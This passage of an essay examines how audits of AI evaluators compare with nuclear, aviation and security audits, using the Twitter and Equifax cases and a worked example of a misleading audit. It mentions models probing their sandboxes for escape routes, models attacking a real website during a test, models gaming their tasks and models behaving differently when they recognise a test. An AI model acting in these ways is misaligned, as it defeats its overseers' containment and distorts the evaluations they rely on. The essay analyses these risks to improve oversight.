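Audit cycles rely on most of what the auditor saw last year still being there. The accounting firm EY's brochure *How can ISO certifications help you compete* (2026) describes a full audit in the first year, surveillance audits in the next two, and then recertification. An evaluator that builds a new environment for each run might create and delete 3,000 in a weekend, so an auditor who visits once a year might never see one that affected a result.

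The evaluator can build every environment from one approved master copy and use software to compare each environment with the master before the model starts. If a comparison takes ten seconds, checking all 3,000 environments takes a little over eight hours of computer time, and many checks can run at once. Few factories can check their products this thoroughly. A valve maker, for example, can't check every property of every valve, because some of the tests would destroy it.

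The comparison has to cover the contents of the files. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements in which 298 web pages changed between visits, but 294 of them stayed exactly the same length. A check that compared only file sizes would have missed nearly every change. Some settings, such as a cloud company's firewall rules, may be stored outside the copied files, so the evaluator still needs a live connection test.

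Even a perfect comparison shows only that the environments match the master. If the master contains a supposedly fictional company name that belongs to a real company, all 3,000 copies will contain it and pass.

### Conditions that change after approval

A web address may be unregistered when someone approves it, but anyone can register it minutes later. Physical industries also have to recheck earlier findings, though estimates of earthquake risk, for example, change over years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had American nuclear plants reassess their earthquake and flood risks. Airlines also keep monitoring their maintenance programmes between audits.

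Sealing the network is the best answer, because the model then can't reach any new website. If a test needs the internet, the evaluator should recheck the invented names before each run and also allow access only to approved addresses. The recheck alone isn't enough because, in a run as long as Anthropic's 34-hour one, a new website could take one of those names in hour 30.

### A tested object that acts on its surroundings

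Engineers do test things that can damage their surroundings. Before the FAA approves a jet engine, its manufacturer has to show that the casing can contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. Engineers can calculate the blade's energy and build the casing to withstand it. A model is harder to contain because it may search for weak points in its environment and try hundreds of routes out, including some its testers never considered.

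A dishonest employee is a closer comparison, and security teams have long planned for that threat. Irregular thinks models pose a very different risk, because their normal activity follows different patterns from an employee's and few tools exist to protect outsiders from an automated insider with hacking skills. It believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may not hold as models become stronger.

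Irregular has an interest in how people see its failures, but it is probably right about stronger models. A pump will put the same demands on a test bench six months after an operator approves it, but a sandbox that held one model may not hold its successor.

### Work that can move overnight

Airlines report changes in their list of contractors every month, but an AI evaluator can give a freelancer in another country a job that ends before the next monthly list is due. An auditor who visits the evaluator's office may meet none of the people who built the environment.

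Still, digital work can be easier to trace than physical parts. A factory can send steel to an unapproved heat-treatment shop without leaving a record its customers would see, whereas a freelancer needs an account on the developer's systems. The developer can approve named people instead of buildings and block everyone else. But an engineer could still lend someone an account, and these controls don't help an auditor who needs to interview a freelancer abroad who has no contract with the developer and doesn't want to talk.

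### Too few failures to set an interval

An airline can audit a contractor more often if the contractor's parts keep failing, but AI evaluators have few known incidents to guide that decision. An evaluator that has completed 30 similar jobs without a known failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10% per job, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 such jobs, and by then the models would have changed many times. Some failures also go unnoticed, as the January 2026 break-in did for months.

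Nuclear operators have few serious accidents to learn from either, and their usual three-year interval looks more like a convention than a calculated figure. Lawfare describes a similar difficulty with fire codes that set performance goals for buildings, since that performance is difficult or impossible to measure until there is a fire.

The evaluator can count smaller faults instead, such as failed connection tests. Twelve failures in 3,000 environments would be a rate of 0.4%, with a confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.7%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a large change in how well the firm sets up its networks, but it doesn't measure how often a model would exploit an open connection. The developer still has to use judgement to decide how often to audit, and can add an audit whenever the model, the environment or the staff change substantially.

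### How much copying and checking can solve

Digital work is sometimes easier to audit than physical work, which is the best argument against the sceptic. Anthropic could rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with one added reminder, whereas investigators of the ValuJet crash couldn't reload the aircraft with correctly labelled boxes and see what happened. A second auditor can examine an exact copy of an environment a year later if the evaluator kept the files and the developer kept the model.

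Copying an environment exactly resolves most of the complaint about rebuilt environments. Automatic checks and a sealed network also prevent much of the trouble caused by changing websites and moving staff. But an exact copy doesn't show what a stronger model might try in that environment, and checking can't make up for the missing history of failures. Copying is least useful for deciding whether the evaluator chose the right test.

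### When a perfect procedure measures the wrong thing

A test is valid if its result supports the conclusion people draw from it. An auditor can confirm that an evaluator followed its procedure and kept honest records without learning whether the test was valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that if an audit is badly designed, a top grade for independence and evidence means only that its irrelevant findings are well supported.

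Calibration laboratories have less trouble showing that their tests reflect real use, because the pressure on the bench is the same quantity as the pressure in the plant. An AI evaluator uses a few dozen invented tasks to judge what criminals could do with a model in thousands of situations, and has to argue that the tasks are a good guide to those situations.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results apply outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation. Mallen still sees some value in evaluations, and he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

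A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Inspectors could follow the procedure exactly and still get a misleading result, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Developers can look for ordinary misbehaviour by monitoring models in use, but it would be too dangerous to release a model to find out whether it can help a novice make a pathogen.

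### A clean audit and a false conclusion

Suppose a developer decides it can release a model without cyber filters if the model would break into fewer than 10% of small companies' networks. An evaluator builds 40 simulated company networks and gives the model five attempts at each. The model breaks in on 8 of the 200 attempts, or 4%. An auditor then checks the evaluator's work.

| Audit item | What the auditor finds | Result |
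|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Every login belongs to an engineer named in a permission dated before the work | Pass |
| Competence | The engineers have found flaws in real systems, and a known solution works on all 40 networks | Pass |
| Isolation | Connection attempts from inside fail, while the same tool works on a machine that is online | Pass |
| Records | The evaluator and the developer both list the same 200 runs | Pass |
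| Cheating | Reviewers find no shortcuts in the eight successes | Pass |
| Repeat test | A second team uses the same networks and gets 5% | Pass |

The developer concludes that the model could break into about 4% of small companies and releases it. But the evaluator's engineers, being good at security, had given every simulated company up-to-date software and strong passwords, then added one difficult flaw. Suppose 30% of real small companies run old, unpatched software, and the model could get into 60% of those. Even if it could get into only 4% of the others, the overall rate would be

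0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 4% ≈ 21%

This is more than twice the developer's limit. More runs wouldn't have helped. If the runs are independent, increasing their number from 200 to 20,000 would have cut the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the estimate would have stayed near 4%. The second team got a similar result because it used the same networks.

The figures are invented, but real systems can be much weaker than a test designer expects. Irregular says the real website that models attacked by mistake lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily exploit it.

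Passing the isolation check could also have lowered the score. Isolation makes a test safer but may make it less valid, because real attackers use the internet. Even if the evaluator copies useful material into the environment beforehand, it has to guess what an attacker would look up.

An auditor could have caught the main error by asking the evaluator which small companies it had in mind and how it knew what their networks were like. Someone who tests small companies' security for a living would probably have noticed the problem within an afternoon. The auditor could also have approved only the narrower claim that the model got into well-maintained simulated networks on 4% of its attempts. That claim is true but isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

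### What Twitter's assessors examined

Information security audits are a fairer comparison than audits of valves, because information security auditors examine software, settings and access rights. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Twitter to build a security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years.

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Twitter, Inc.'s Information Security Program* covers September 2017 to September 2019, and EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Twitter's Information Security Program* covers the next two years. Both accounting firms concluded that the programme was effective enough to give reasonable assurance that consumers' private information was protected.

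In July 2020, during the period EY assessed, hackers took over dozens of prominent Twitter accounts. They had phoned employees, posed as IT staff and obtained logins for internal tools, according to Fox Business' *Twitter hackers trick employees by posing as IT workers, NY probe finds*. New York's financial regulator also found that Twitter had lacked a chief information security officer since December 2019, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*.

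PwC and EY each examined a statement written by Twitter's management. Twitter based its programme on a general international standard, ISO/IEC 27002, and added its own criteria. EY checked that the criteria were complete, but only against the risks that Twitter's own assessment had identified. If Twitter overlooked a risk, the criteria could pass without covering it.

Both firms also declined to judge whether Twitter obeyed security-related laws, and PwC excluded privacy laws too. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Auditors Missed Lapses Later Exposed by Whistleblower* (2022) reports that Twitter paid a $150 million penalty in 2022 because, from 2013 to 2019, it targeted advertising using email addresses that people had supplied for security purposes. PwC's favourable report covers part of that period.

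EY interviewed Twitter staff, watched controls in operation and inspected documents, and it says it never relied on interviews alone. Twitter also briefed EY regularly on breaches. EY warns in its report that people make mistakes and can get around controls, so one successful hack doesn't prove its opinion wrong. Much of the public copy is redacted, and outsiders can't tell how EY weighed the hack.

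According to Lawfare, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, made the more serious allegation in 2022 that Twitter had never complied with the FTC's order, and that more than half its staff still had privileged access to live systems and sensitive user data in 2021. If he was right, the assessors had missed a lasting weakness. Twitter said his allegations were full of inaccuracies, and EY declined to comment, Bloomberg Law reported.

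Lawfare explains that in accounting, "assessment", the FTC's term, means that the client defines the basis for the evaluation and the accountant certifies that the client meets it. The FTC went further in its 2023 settlement with Drizly, an online alcohol seller, which requires the assessor to identify specific evidence and forbids findings that rest mainly on management's word. A developer could put both requirements in an evaluator's contract. Twitter petitioned the FTC in May 2026 to reopen the order against it. Twitter (2026) called its original failures "specific, bounded". It is unclear whether the FTC has ruled on the petition.

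### The certificate at Equifax

CertifyPoint, a unit of EY, had audited the American credit-reporting company Equifax every year since 2011 and certified that it met international security standards, according to Lawfare. The audits covered Equifax's processes for updating software, fixing bugs and detecting intrusions, according to BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, which summarises a MarketWatch article. It is unclear exactly which computer systems the certificate covered.

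On 9 March 2017, Equifax's IT team learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a program it used, and was told to patch it within 48 hours, but the flaw wasn't patched. Hackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice until 29 July. They had access to the personal information of 143 million people, by the count at the time.

Equifax's procedures set a 48-hour deadline for urgent patches, but its systems failed to find the flaw, HSToday reports. After investigating, Equifax also blamed weak detection and poor separation between databases, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. An auditor who read the procedures might have been satisfied with the deadline. An auditor could have tested the process by placing a harmless decoy with a known flaw on the network and checking whether Equifax's scans found it.

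EY CertifyPoint suspended the certificate only after the breach (Lawfare says it was revoked). Similarly, attackers stole the card details of Target's customers in 2013, two months after the retailer passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard.

Equifax's British subsidiary had outsourced the processing of British consumers' data to its American parent but remained responsible for it. Britain's financial regulator found that the subsidiary had known about serious patching problems at the parent before the breach and had done nothing (FCA, 2023), so an audit that reported those problems again might not have changed much.

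These cases give an AI developer good reason to set the audit criteria itself, and to have the auditor test live systems as well as the procedures for running them. They don't prove that security audits are useless, because an audit that prevents a breach rarely makes the news.

### Which practices transfer

The ratings below are judgements about how well practices from nuclear power and aviation would work for AI evaluators.

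| Audit practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer remains responsible for work it contracts out | Unchanged | The customer chose the supplier, whatever the supplier does |
| People who check the work are independent of the schedule | Unchanged | A launch date creates much the same pressure as a late aircraft |
| A finding stays open until someone has traced its cause and any other affected work | Unchanged | A faulty setting can affect many customers, like a bad batch of steel |
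| Approval covers one site and one type of product | With alteration | The developer should approve named people, environment versions and types of test, because work can change sites overnight |
| The inspector compares the product with an approved design | With alteration | This works for the environment but not for the model |
| The buyer inspects goods on delivery | With alteration | Software can check every environment before use, but a person has to check the master copy |
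| The buyer verifies critical characteristics | With alteration | An auditor can verify isolation and scoring, but experts haven't agreed on what makes a test of danger valid |
| The auditor reads a random sample of records | With alteration | A small sample would probably miss a rare break-in, so the auditor should add runs with unusual traffic |
| The customer watches operating data between audits | With alteration | Network traffic and small faults have to replace the failure rates of parts |
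| Audits take place at fixed intervals | With alteration | A new model or environment should also trigger one |
| A good record earns longer intervals | Does not transfer | Evaluators have too few comparable jobs, and some failures go unnoticed |
| Approval of a test setup carries over to the next product | Does not transfer | A stronger model may escape from a setup that held an earlier one |
| A bench result predicts performance in service | Does not transfer | No established theory connects scores on invented tasks with harm in the real world |
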